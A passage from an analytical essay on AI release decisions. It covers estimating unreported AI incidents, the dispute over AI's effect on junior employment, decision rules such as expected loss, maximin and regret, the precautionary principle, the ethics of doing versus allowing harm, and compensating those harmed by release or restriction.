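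Other faults make the estimate too high. If one database specialises in cars and the other in chatbots, they will share few incidents even if each covers its own field well. The assessor may also fail to notice that two entries describe the same incident. Missing five of the ten shared entries in the original example would double the estimate to 800.

With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (Bhuyan and Chatterjee, 2022) develops such a method and applies it to illness after the Gulf War and the September 11 attacks. But no such method can count incidents that could never reach any list, such as fraud that victims never discover.

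### Measured under-reporting in medicine

To measure how many side effects go unreported, drug safety researchers have searched for cases themselves and checked how many had reached the official reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) collected 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median rate of under-reporting was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

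At the median under-reporting rate of 94%, 60 reports would represent 1,000 reactions. At rates from 82% to 98%, they would represent about 330 to 3,000. The median was only somewhat lower, at 85%, among studies that looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug.

Even within medicine, the reporting rate varies enormously with the kind of harm, so it would be a mistake to multiply every count of AI incidents by 17 based on these studies. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction reached the national programme, and a study at one Australian centre in which staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions. *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British reports with hospital admissions for 20 types of reaction.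 Depending on the type, the number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of recorded admissions.

The medical studies show that there can be a great deal of harm even when few cases are reported and doctors know how to report them. A developer could measure the reporting rate for AI harms in the same way, for instance by funding researchers to interview staff at 500 clinics. If they found 40 incidents involving AI, of which three were in a public database, the reporting rate would be 7.5%, with a margin of error from roughly 2% to 20%. That range is wide, but it would apply to harms involving AI rather than to those in the medical studies.

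### AI incident records in 2026

Public records of AI incidents come mainly from the news. The best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, added 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that such counts depend on how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often each use does harm. If reporting habits stayed the same and people used AI twice as much, a 55% rise in incidents would mean that the rate of harm per use had fallen by 22%.

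Editors' choices also affect the counts. The database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026, but some concern older events, and the batch includes a cluster of reports from Kosovo (Atherton, 2026). *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the database's entries come almost exclusively from English-language media.

These habits make the two-database formula hard to use for AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate monitor, but it also collects news articles. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that classifies the AI Incident Database's own records, so comparing those two would not help estimate how many incidents are missing. An assessor could get a more independent second list from hospital records, insurance claims or a survey.

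A single entry can also represent thousands of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of the 2025 cases came from three entries about whole groups of users, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI. This increase therefore mostly reflects new information and does not show that the harm grew 5,000-fold.

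Companies reveal little about harm to outsiders. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the documents the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. Their filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democracy.

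In one example, a 2024 change to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, mentioned no risk of that type in its filings before or after the change. It did disclose the type of risk involved when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. US law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a harm spread across a country's readers seldom leads to a lawsuit that would worry investors. Even the 67% figure is generous, because nearly half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

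New reporting laws will fill only part of this gap. Mengesha and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the EU's AI Act provides for serious incidents to be reported to the authorities but does not require anyone to combine or publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a handful of leading developers and the most serious events. The researchers found no other jurisdiction that required or encouraged reports specifically about AI. Most everyday harms would therefore stay out of public view even if every company obeyed these laws.

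### Measuring benefits that never arrive

Reporting systems cannot record the benefits people miss when they lack access to an AI system, such as a repair that nobody made. An assessor can estimate these losses only by comparing people who have access with similar people who do not. The comparison is most reliable when places are scarce and a lottery decides who gets them.

Suppose 1,000 volunteer maintainers apply to use a flaw-finding model, and the developer can support only 500 at first, so it picks them at random. After three months, maintainers with access have repaired an average of 12 serious flaws each, and those without it have repaired 9. The restriction has therefore prevented about three repairs per excluded maintainer, or about 1,500 in all. If the developer had instead chosen the 500 most experienced applicants, they would probably have repaired more flaws even without the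 model, and the comparison would have exaggerated the benefit of access.

Applicants may also affect each other. If two of them maintain the same program and only one wins a place, the winner may repair flaws that the other would have found, which makes access look more valuable than it is. The developer can avoid this by running the lottery among programs instead of people. Where a lottery is impossible, assessors can look for sudden changes in access, such as Italy's ChatGPT ban, or compare places that gained access at different times, as Wardell did with the drug lag.

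### The dispute over young workers

Even when records clearly show a loss, its cause may be disputed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

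Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that much of what looks like an effect of AI comes from remote work, which makes it harder for companies to supervise and train beginners. The two explanations are hard to separate because they largely apply to the same occupations. Software developers, for example, rank near the top for both AI exposure and remote work.

Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia up to 2025. When they considered AI alone, each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with a fall of 1.34 percentage points in the share of hires going to junior workers. Considering AI and remote work together reduced the AI figure to 0.41, but reduced the remote work figure only from 1.69 to 1.42. A second analysis, which compared companies, gave similar results.

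Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation on their own data. For young workers, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 18 percentage points. Adjusting for remote work reduced it to 15 points, and adjusting for education reduced it to 9. Adjusting for both, along with interest rates, reduced it to 8, which was no longer statistically significant. But AI may replace the kind of knowledge that people learn at college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

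Differences in data may explain much of the two teams' disagreement. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and classed workers as junior by their position and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and age. The payroll sample is also not typical of the whole country. Its gap between 2022 and 2024 was 13 points, compared with 2 points in a national survey, though the two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services.

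The timing supports both sides. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, likewise concludes that remote work has contributed to young graduates' difficulties, which began before AI was in wide use. But the payroll gap kept widening until mid-2026 and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, a pattern that remote work wouldn't obviously produce.

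Both probably contributed, and they may have interacted if companies found jobs easier to automate after reorganising them for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal, and Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI.

### Putting a disputed cause into a decision

An assessor can still use evidence like this by working out how much of the gap AI would have to explain to change the decision. In an invented example, a developer is deciding whether to restrict a new office agent for a year. Exposed occupations would have employed a million young people if they had kept pace, so the 19% gap amounts to 190,000 jobs. Releasing the agent would remove a tenth as many jobs as AI already has. Restricting it would prevent that loss but deprive users of benefits that the decision-maker values as much as 6,000 jobs.

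| Assumption about the gap | Share due to AI | Jobs the restriction would save |
|---|---|---|
| AI had no effect | 0% | 0 |
| Lambert and Schindler, allowing for remote work | About 30% | 5,700 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, allowing for all three factors | About 45% | 8,550 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, allowing for remote work | About 85% | 16,150 |
| AI caused the whole gap | 100% | 19,000 |

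The middle three shares show how much of each estimate remained after the adjustments, so they are only rough proxies for the share that AI caused. The restriction is worthwhile if AI caused more than about 32% of the gap (6,000 / 19,000). The evidence falls on both sides of that figure, so better research could change the decision. If users stood to lose benefits worth 20,000 jobs, the restriction would not be worthwhile even if AI had caused the whole gap, so the developer would not need to settle the cause.

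Substitutes also change the threshold. If 60% of the employers would buy a rival's agent instead, the restriction would save at most 7,600 jobs, and AI would have to account for 79% of the gap. In that case, the dispute about remote work might matter less than a survey of what employers would buy.

### Identified victims and empty cells

Some of the people who lose from an AI decision are harder to picture than others. A worker who loses a job to software knows it and can tell a reporter, but a graduate whom nobody hired can't know which job would otherwise have existed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the relative decline in employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI came from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving their jobs.

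In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that the public will send money to save a particular sick girl but hardly reacts when too little tax revenue lets hospitals decline and a few more people die as a result. Psychologists call this the identified-victim effect. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic let people donate part of $5 to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about a seven-year-old girl named Rokia gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced the average gift to $1.43.

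The effect may be weaker than it appeared in this experiment. When Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated it with about 1,000 people in 2023, they found no preference for the identified girl. But news coverage can produce a similar bias whatever individual readers feel, because journalists need someone to interview. An assessor can guard against this bias by describing every harm in the same form, with a number and a typical case for each option.

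The bias can also work against caution. A patient who could not get an AI diagnosis because of a restriction can be easy to picture, while the people the restriction protects from fraud will never know they were targets.

Leaving out an uncertain number can also distort a comparison, because a spreadsheet usually treats an empty cell as zero. Suppose release would close 35 clinics, and restriction would close between 10 and 60 by preventing repairs. If an assessor omits the second figure because it is too uncertain, restriction will appear better by 35 clinics, even though the estimate rules out zero closures. With the range included, restriction could be anything from 25 clinics better to 25 clinics worse.

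### The same standard of evidence for both sides

An assessor who refuses to enter zero can make the opposite mistake and count any harm they can imagine. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance to 8,000. If no evidence can distinguish those two probabilities, the assessor can justify almost any restriction by choosing the larger one. An advocate can justify release the same way, by claiming a one-in-a-million chance that the model would prevent an epidemic that would otherwise kill everyone.

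One response is to work backwards from harms that have already happened, as an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, recommends. An assessor can do this when listing options. In one of the essay's examples, chatbot users' long conversations weakened a model's safety training. Developers who focused on forbidden outputs had not planned for this danger.

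That approach works well where harms leave records, but it can't deal with the first disaster of its kind. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that solid statistics on AI-assisted weapons may not exist until dangerous systems do, and that waiting for those statistics could mean acting too late. He recommends that companies adopt rough safety commitments early and keep revising them. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. His argument about timing is sound, but it doesn't show how large an unmeasured risk an assessor may assume.

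A workable rule is to accept the same kinds of evidence for the harms of release as for the harms of restriction and delay. Mengesha and colleagues rank direct measurement first, then estimates that combine partial sources, then expert judgement. If the experts cannot agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the researchers recommend giving no estimate.

Under this rule, a developer that restricts a model because experts put the chance of a biological attack between 0.1% and 2% must also consider experts' estimates of how much the restriction would slow vaccine research. A developer that requires a record of actual harm before restricting a model can't justify releasing one by citing cures that nobody has found yet. The rule applies only to evidence, so a permanent or catastrophic harm may still deserve more weight than a temporary one of the same expected size. The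 assessor should state that weight openly instead of raising the harm's probability.

Each entry also needs a stated path from the decision to the harm or benefit, a low and a high figure, and an observation that would change those figures. An entry marked "unknown" should not be treated as zero or as decisive. Breaking such an entry into steps can help. Experts may differ by a factor of 10,000 on the chance that a model leads to an epidemic but agree much more closely on whether it would help a trained biologist complete a particular laboratory procedure, and the developer can test whether it does.

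## Choosing between options that all do harm

An assessor who has estimated the effects of release, restriction and delay may find that every option harms somebody. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing in that situation, and these can lead to different choices even when applied to the same estimates.

### Three rules and one table

The table below is hypothetical. A developer is choosing among three options for its flaw-finding model, and the assessor has put all the losses on one scale, including benefits that people would miss out on. Restriction causes a loss of 30 even if the safeguards hold, because defenders without access overlook flaws. Delay causes twice that loss in the same case, but it limits the damage if misuse would have been severe.

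| Option | Safeguards hold (80%) | Moderate misuse (17%) | Severe misuse (3%) | Expected loss | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 40 | 300 | 15.8 | 300 | 230 |
| Restrict | 30 | 35 | 120 | 33.55 | 120 | 50 |
| Delay | 60 | 60 | 70 | 60.3 | 70 | 60 |

To find an option's expected loss, the assessor multiplies each loss by its probability and adds the results. Release has an expected loss of 15.8 (0.80 × 0 + 0.17 × 40 + 0.03 × 300), the lowest of the three options.

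An assessor who uses the worst-case rule, or maximin, looks only at each option's largest loss. Delay has the smallest, at 70.

An option's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best option in the same circumstances. If misuse is severe, delay is the best option, with a loss of 70, while release has a regret of 230 and restriction a regret of 50. If the safeguards hold, release is the best option, and delay has a regret of 60. The regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is restriction.

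Each rule therefore favours a different option. A developer that already prefers one option could pick the rule that supports it, so it should choose a rule before seeing the figures or report the results of all three.

### When each rule is defensible

Minimising expected loss makes sense if the probabilities rest on evidence and the developer makes many decisions of similar size. Over 100 such decisions, releasing each time would lose about 1,580 units in total, and restricting each time about 3,355. But minimising expected loss is a poor guide if a single severe loss would be irrecoverable, because it treats a 3% chance of losing 300 units as no worse than a certain loss of 9.

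The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, but it ignores everything except each option's worst case. In the table, it would favour delay even if the chance of severe misuse were one in a million. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, describes a planner who knows how well the current policy works but not how well a new one would. Because the new policy could always turn out to be worse, a planner who follows the rule keeps the current policy whatever the evidence shows.

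The philosopher John Rawls described three conditions that together favour the worst-case rule: nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, the chooser cares little about doing better than the guaranteed minimum, and the other options could end in disaster. An AI developer will seldom meet the second condition. Delay gives up 60 units in the table's most likely case, and that loss could include clinics closing.

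The statistician Leonard Savage found the worst-case rule too pessimistic and suggested the regret rule in 1951 (Dominitz and Manski, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The regret rule suits a developer that has no trustworthy probabilities but cares about missed benefits as well as misuse. It doesn't always lead to a compromise. For example, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses it to choose a climate policy that performs acceptably across many models, and the chosen policy cuts emissions faster.

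Under the regret rule, adding an option nobody wants can change the choice between the others, a weakness Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Suppose the developer adds a fourth option of deleting the model and spending heavily on hospital software, with losses of 200, 150 and 20. The lowest possible loss under severe misuse falls from 70 to 20, so restriction's largest regret rises from 50 to 100, while delay's stays at 60. The rule now favours delay, even though nobody would choose deletion, which has a regret of 200.

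Treating the three circumstances as equally likely doesn't solve the problem of missing probabilities, because the result depends on how the assessor divides up the circumstances. The average losses for three circumstances are 113 for release, 62 for restriction and 63 for delay, which slightly favours restriction. But if the assessor splits severe misuse into attacks on hospitals and attacks on power companies, with the same losses for each, there are four equally likely circumstances and delay has the lowest average loss.

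Every rule depends on which circumstances the assessor lists. Dominitz and Manski warn that a list that is too short can make an option look dominated, meaning that another option is at least as good in every circumstance and better in at least one. Without the severe column, restriction would dominate delay, and the assessor would discard delay even though it has the least harmful worst case.

### The probability at which the choice changes

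The 3% chance of severe misuse is probably the least reliable number in the table. The assessor can calculate how high it would have to be to change the decision. If p is the probability of severe misuse and moderate misuse stays at 17%, the expected losses are:

- release: 6.8 + 300p
- restriction: 30.85 + 90p
- delay: 60 + 10p

Release has the lowest expected loss until p reaches about 11.5%. Restriction is then best until about 36%, and delay above that.

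These switching points are more useful than a single estimate because they show which disagreements and which further tests could change the decision. An expert who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 8% should both choose release, despite the eightfold difference. An expert who puts it at 15% should choose differently, even though 15% is less than double 8%. Choosing wrongly when the true risk is close to a switching point adds little expected loss. If the true risk is 15%, for example, choosing release adds about 7 units.

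The other entries affect the switching points too. If severe misuse after release would do 900 units of harm instead of 300, restriction becomes the better choice at about 3%, which is the assessor's own estimate. The chance of moderate misuse matters less. Raising it from 17% to 50% lowers the first switching point only from 11.5% to about 6%.

### Dividing people between two options

A developer may not have to treat everyone alike. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) shows that someone using the regret rule often does best by giving one treatment to part of a population and another to the rest.

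Suppose 70% of patients with an illness recover under present care, and a medical chatbot would change that to somewhere between 60% and 90%. Under the worst-case rule, no clinic gets the chatbot. Under the regret rule, if every clinic must do the same thing, all of them get it, because using it risks losing 10 percentage points and refusing it risks missing a gain of 20. If the clinics can differ, the share that should get it is the possible gain divided by the sum of the possible gain and loss, 20 / (20 + 10), or 200 out of 300 clinics. The largest regret would then be about 6.7 points, compared with 10 if all of them used it.

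Manski's result assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. That is roughly true of the chatbot but not of a flaw-finding model, because one attacker with access can harm clinics everywhere. Giving the model to two-thirds of applicants could therefore bring nearly all the risk of giving it to everyone. For such a model, varying the safeguards or the timing is usually better than dividing the users by lottery.

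### Precautionary rules and the objection that they forbid everything

Many laws and treaties deal with uncertain dangers through the precautionary principle, which has no single definition. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that, where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

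*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) distinguishes weak versions of the principle from strong ones and reproduces a list of four types. The right-hand column applies each type to the flaw-finding model.

| Type | General rule | For the flaw-finding model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Uncertainty about harm does not rule out regulation | Officials may require safeguards before anyone has proved misuse |
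| Margin of safety | Keep an activity below any level known or predicted to do harm | Block some requests that are probably harmless |
| Best available technology | Require the best protection unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Release only with the strongest safeguards available |
| Prohibition | Ban the activity unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Withhold the model until the developer has shown this |

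Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle but rejects any version that requires regulation whenever harm is possible, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that such a principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option creates some risk. In the case of the flaw-finding model, release, restriction and delay all create risks.

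He thinks people overlook this because they consider only some of the risks. One reason is loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain. People who fear losing what they have may hardly notice a benefit that a precaution prevents. Another reason is that people worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and may pay little attention to how likely they are.

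Defenders of precaution have replied by narrowing the principle. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited it to cases that meet Rawls's three conditions. Hopster, writing about climate change, applies it only when cost–benefit analysis doesn't give an answer and the threat is a realistic possibility. The European Commission's guidelines, which Sunstein largely approves of, require officials to examine the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting.

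Sunstein himself leaves room for a limited rule. In *Laws of Fear*, he called maximin appealing when probabilities are missing, especially for extremely bad outcomes. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls it generally a terrible idea for regulation but attractive under four conditions: the worst case is very bad and fairly likely; the worst case is unlikely but so bad that its expected loss is still large; extreme outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones; or nobody can assign probabilities. The first two conditions also justify strong precautions under the expected-loss rule, so maximin adds to that rule mainly when probabilities are missing.

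The limited principle is most helpful when only one of the options could lead to a catastrophe. If publishing a model's weights might enable an epidemic and hosting the model would not, the principle favours hosting. If withholding the model might also prevent researchers from stopping an epidemic, and both dangers are realistic, the principle does not settle the choice.

Another problem with giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe is that a developer would have to cut the risk from two in a billion to one in a billion even if that meant closing 1,000 clinics. A firm limit avoids this problem, because once the risk is below the limit, the developer can weigh further reductions against the harm they would do. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) discusses an argument by the philosopher Martin Peterson that precise versions of the absolute-priority principle are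 incoherent.

Some scholars think AI already meets the conditions for precaution. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, recommends a maximin approach because many experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe that nobody can measure precisely. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle in international law extends beyond the environment to dangerous technologies, and could therefore require states to regulate AI.

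Tokson suggests estimating the risk of extinction by multiplying the chances of separate steps, such as developers building AI more capable than humans and the AI having goals that conflict with ours. With guesses of 50%, 40% and 20% for three steps, the result is 4%. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the result could be anything from 0.5% to 32%. This range supports Tokson's main point, that regulators shouldn't wait for exact figures. It supports maximin less, because even 0.5% is high enough to justify strong precautions under the expected-loss rule.

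He also slightly overstates expert opinion when he writes that a majority of experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% did so, depending on how the question was worded.

### Doing harm and allowing it

The rules so far treat harms of the same size alike, but many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Someone who pushes a swimmer under the water does harm, while someone who walks past a drowning swimmer allows it. This distinction favours withholding a model less than it may seem to. A developer might conclude that releasing a model does harm while withholding it merely allows harm, and so withhold the model when in doubt.

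A developer that has never released its model is like the owner of the only boat on a lake who stays indoors while a swimmer calls for help. The owner allows the drowning rather than causing it, but because he controls the boat, he has a much stronger duty to act than a passer-by without one. He is less responsible if a neighbour has an equally good boat, just as the developer is less responsible if a rival offers a similar model.

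Withdrawing a model from people who already rely on it is harder to classify as doing or allowing harm. Jeff McMahan argued in 1993 that it can matter who provided the help. Someone who stops giving aid that requires their own continuing effort usually allows harm, whereas someone who removes aid that another person is providing does harm. On this view, Anthropic would have allowed harm if it had chosen to withdraw Fable 5 from its customers. The US government, which ordered Anthropic to cut people off, came closer to doing whatever harm resulted. A regulator that bans a useful model therefore can't assume that it is only allowing harm.

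It is also unclear whether releasing a system counts as doing harm when someone else carries out the attack. Some philosophers treat enabling harm as a separate category, between doing harm and allowing it. The attacker is chiefly responsible, but the developer can still be partly to blame. A shopkeeper who sells petrol to a man threatening to burn down a house shares the blame for the fire. Most releases are more like selling kitchen knives, because the seller knows that a few customers will misuse them but not which ones. The developer's share of the blame depends on how likely serious misuse was and how easily the developer could have prevented it. That share is greater if the developer keeps serving an account after seeing signs of an attack.

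An assessor can test whether the distinction would affect the decision by counting all of the loss from release as harm done and all of the loss from restriction as harm allowed. In the table, release has an expected loss of 15.8 and restriction 33.55, so restriction becomes the better choice only if a unit of harm done counts for more than 2.1 times as much as a unit of harm allowed (33.55 / 15.8). For delay, the threshold is 3.8. People who disagree about the exact weight may still agree that it is below 2, or above 4.

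Philosophers also distinguish intended harm from harm that is only foreseen. A pilot who bombs a weapons factory may know that the blast will kill people nearby, but a pilot who bombs the same people to spread terror intends their deaths, which many consider worse. This distinction rarely helps in choosing between release and restriction, because developers normally don't intend harm in either case. One test of intent is whether the plan would fail if nobody were hurt. A developer that releases a model gradually to find its faults could still succeed if no one were hurt. A company that withheld a fix so that attacks would ruin a rival would need the harm to happen, so it could not excuse the harm as a side effect of delay.

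### Whether a lesser evil is permitted or required

In the best-known example of a lesser evil, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most philosophers who discuss the case think the bystander is allowed to divert the trolley but doesn't have to.

In *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, Frowe (2018) argues that the bystander must ordinarily divert the trolley. She treats such cases as rescues, which people have a duty to carry out unless the burden on them is too great. If diverting the trolley is justified and places little burden on the bystander, refusing is therefore wrong.

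*Must we turn the trolley?* (Lillehammer, 2023) defends the usual view that diverting the trolley is optional, and *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options* (Gordon-Solmon, 2023) looks for the best defence of such options. One reply to Frowe is that being a killer is itself a heavy burden, which nobody has to accept for strangers. Another is that the reasons on the two sides may be too different to compare exactly. Someone torn between becoming a nurse and becoming a musician may still be torn after learning that the nursing job pays $100 more. Similarly, the reasons for saving five people and for not killing one may remain in rough balance even if the number saved rises to six. On this second reply, diverting the trolley still becomes a duty once it would save enough people.

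Suppose a developer knew that releasing a model would prevent 50 clinic closures through repairs and cause 10 through misuse. On Frowe's view, it would have to release the model unless that required too great a sacrifice from the company. On the other view, it might be free to withhold it. A regulator has a weaker claim to that freedom than a private bystander, because protecting the public is its job and refusing to choose leaves people at risk.

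Real decisions are less clear because nobody knows the outcomes in advance. The bystander knows that diverting the trolley will save a net four lives, while the developer in the table knows only that release will probably do less harm than restriction and might do much more. Before asking whether it must choose the lesser evil, the developer has to decide whether "lesser evil" means the option with the lowest expected loss or the one with the least harmful worst case.

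### Omission bias

People may prefer a harmful omission to a less harmful act even when they can give no moral reason for it. Psychologists call this omission bias. In a 1990 study by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron that used hypothetical vaccines, many people said they would not vaccinate a child even when the vaccine was less likely than the disease to kill the child. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb later questioned the method and found little sign of the bias in their own experiments, so its strength is uncertain. A preference for omissions also isn't necessarily a bias if doing harm is worse than allowing it.

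In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for status quo bias that an assessor can adapt. Suppose a developer has given 1,000 volunteer maintainers access to its model and refuses to admit another 1,000 because of the risk of misuse. The assessor can ask whether the developer would also remove the first 1,000 if that reduced the risk by the same amount. If it wouldn't, the developer should be able to explain why the present number is right. There may be a good reason, such as the disruption of losing a tool or the first group's greater experience. If nobody can find one, the developer may simply be favouring what it already does.

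The opposite bias is also possible. Executives who have announced a launch date may come to treat release as the default and demand special justification for any delay. The same test is to ask whether they would pay as much to bring a March launch forward to January as they would to avoid postponing a January launch to March.

### Fairness to those who bear the harm

Two options with the same total loss can affect people very differently. In one, 50 large companies each lose one unit, which their insurers repay. In the other, five rural clinics each lose 10 units and have to close. An assessor who has already listed the affected groups and checked how losses add up can see this difference, but the expected-loss rule gives it no weight.

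The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that whether people impose similar risks on each other matters to a victim's claim to compensation. Drivers endanger one another to a similar degree, and each benefits from being able to drive. A patient whose clinic is attacked with a released model posed no such danger to the developer, may never have used the model and had no chance to refuse the risk. On Fletcher's account, that patient has a stronger claim to compensation than a driver hurt by the ordinary risks of traffic.

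Restriction can be unfair too. If a developer admits only large companies, small clinics may have to go without the system so that everybody else is protected from misuse. A group that loses a little from each of ten decisions may lose a great deal overall, so if two options are about equally good, the developer has reason to choose the one that doesn't harm the same group again. It can also use some of the gains to protect that group, for example by paying for repairs at the clinics most exposed to attack.

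### What the people harmed are owed afterwards

A choice can be right and still leave the chooser with obligations. In a 1973 essay on what he called dirty hands, the political philosopher Michael Walzer imagined a politician who opposes torture but orders the torture of a rebel leader to find bombs hidden around a city. Walzer thought the order might be right in the circumstances but still make the politician guilty of a moral wrong. He argued that a good politician would acknowledge the guilt and accept some penalty.

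Critics find it contradictory to say that someone acted rightly and is also guilty. They can explain the feeling of guilt as a useful habit that keeps politicians from using torture too readily. The comparison with AI is limited, because the politician deliberately harms a particular person, whereas a developer usually imposes a risk on people it can't identify. A company could also use talk of tragic choices to make a profitable release look noble. But Walzer is right on the practical point that showing the other options were worse doesn't settle what a decision-maker owes the people it harmed, whether by releasing a system or restricting it.

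A Minnesota court reached a similar conclusion about property in 1910. A crew had kept its ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves damaged the dock by driving the ship against it. The court held that the crew had been right to stay, but that the ship's owner had to pay $500 for the damage because the ship had been saved at the dock owner's expense.

Vaccines are a closer comparison with AI because the harm is a known side effect of something that benefits the public. The United States taxes most routine vaccines at 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, and uses the money to compensate people with recognised injuries, who don't have to prove that a manufacturer was negligent. A levy on AI services could similarly pay to help clinics recover from attacks.

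Proving who is entitled to the money would be harder. Suppose, as in the earlier estimate, that publishing a model's weights raises clinic closures from 40 a year to 75. If nobody can tell which closures the model caused, each closed clinic has a 47% chance of being one of the additional 35. A court that required each clinic to show that the model more likely than not caused its closure would compensate none of them. A fund could instead pay all 75 clinics 47% of their losses. The total would match the harm, although some clinics would receive too much and others too little.

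People harmed by restrictions are even harder to identify than people harmed by releases. If developers have to compensate only those harmed by releases, they will have a financial reason to withhold models. A developer or government can offset this incentive by paying for help for affected groups when it restricts a model, such as grants for maintainers without access and emergency support for clinics.

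Howell argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024) that some harm is inevitable while society learns about new AI applications, because regulators can't prevent outcomes that nobody can foresee. Howell therefore recommends rules for specific uses and ways to redress harm. This works when money can repair the loss and the company can afford to pay. But compensation can't bring back a dead patient, and a company that caused an epidemic could pay for only a small part of the damage. For harms like these, developers still need limits before release.

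### An order of work

The developer's first step with the table is to remove dominated options, a step on which Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus among researchers. None of the original three is dominated. But suppose somebody proposes delaying the same release by six months without repairing anything, with losses of 60, 90 and 320. Immediate release is better in all three circumstances, so the developer can discard the idle delay without estimating any probabilities.

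The next step is to look for a mixed option. Suppose the developer could admit vetted users for two months and then open the service to everyone unless the trial revealed severe misuse. The loss would be 10 if the safeguards hold and 37 if misuse is moderate. Severe misuse would bring a loss of 110 if the trial reveals it and 290 if the trial doesn't. The assessor expects the trial to reveal severe misuse nine times out of ten.

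The developer then applies firm limits, which it should have set before seeing the results. Suppose it won't accept more than a 1% chance of losing over 250 units. Immediate release fails because its chance of such a loss is 3%. The trial passes because the chance that misuse is severe and the trial misses it is 0.3%. The trial would still pass if it caught severe misuse only two-thirds of the time.

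| Option | Expected loss | Chance of losing over 250 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 15.8 | 3% | 230 |
| Trial, then release | 18.1 | 0.3% | 220 |
| Restrict | 33.55 | 0% | 50 |
| Delay | 60.3 | 0% | 60 |

The developer compares the remaining options only after this step. Of the options within the limit, the trial has the lowest expected loss, though it is about 2.3 units higher than that of immediate release, which the limit rules out. A developer with good evidence that the trial would expose severe misuse should choose the trial. If the nine-in-ten figure is only a guess, the developer has reason to prefer restriction, because the trial's largest regret is more than four times as high as restriction's.

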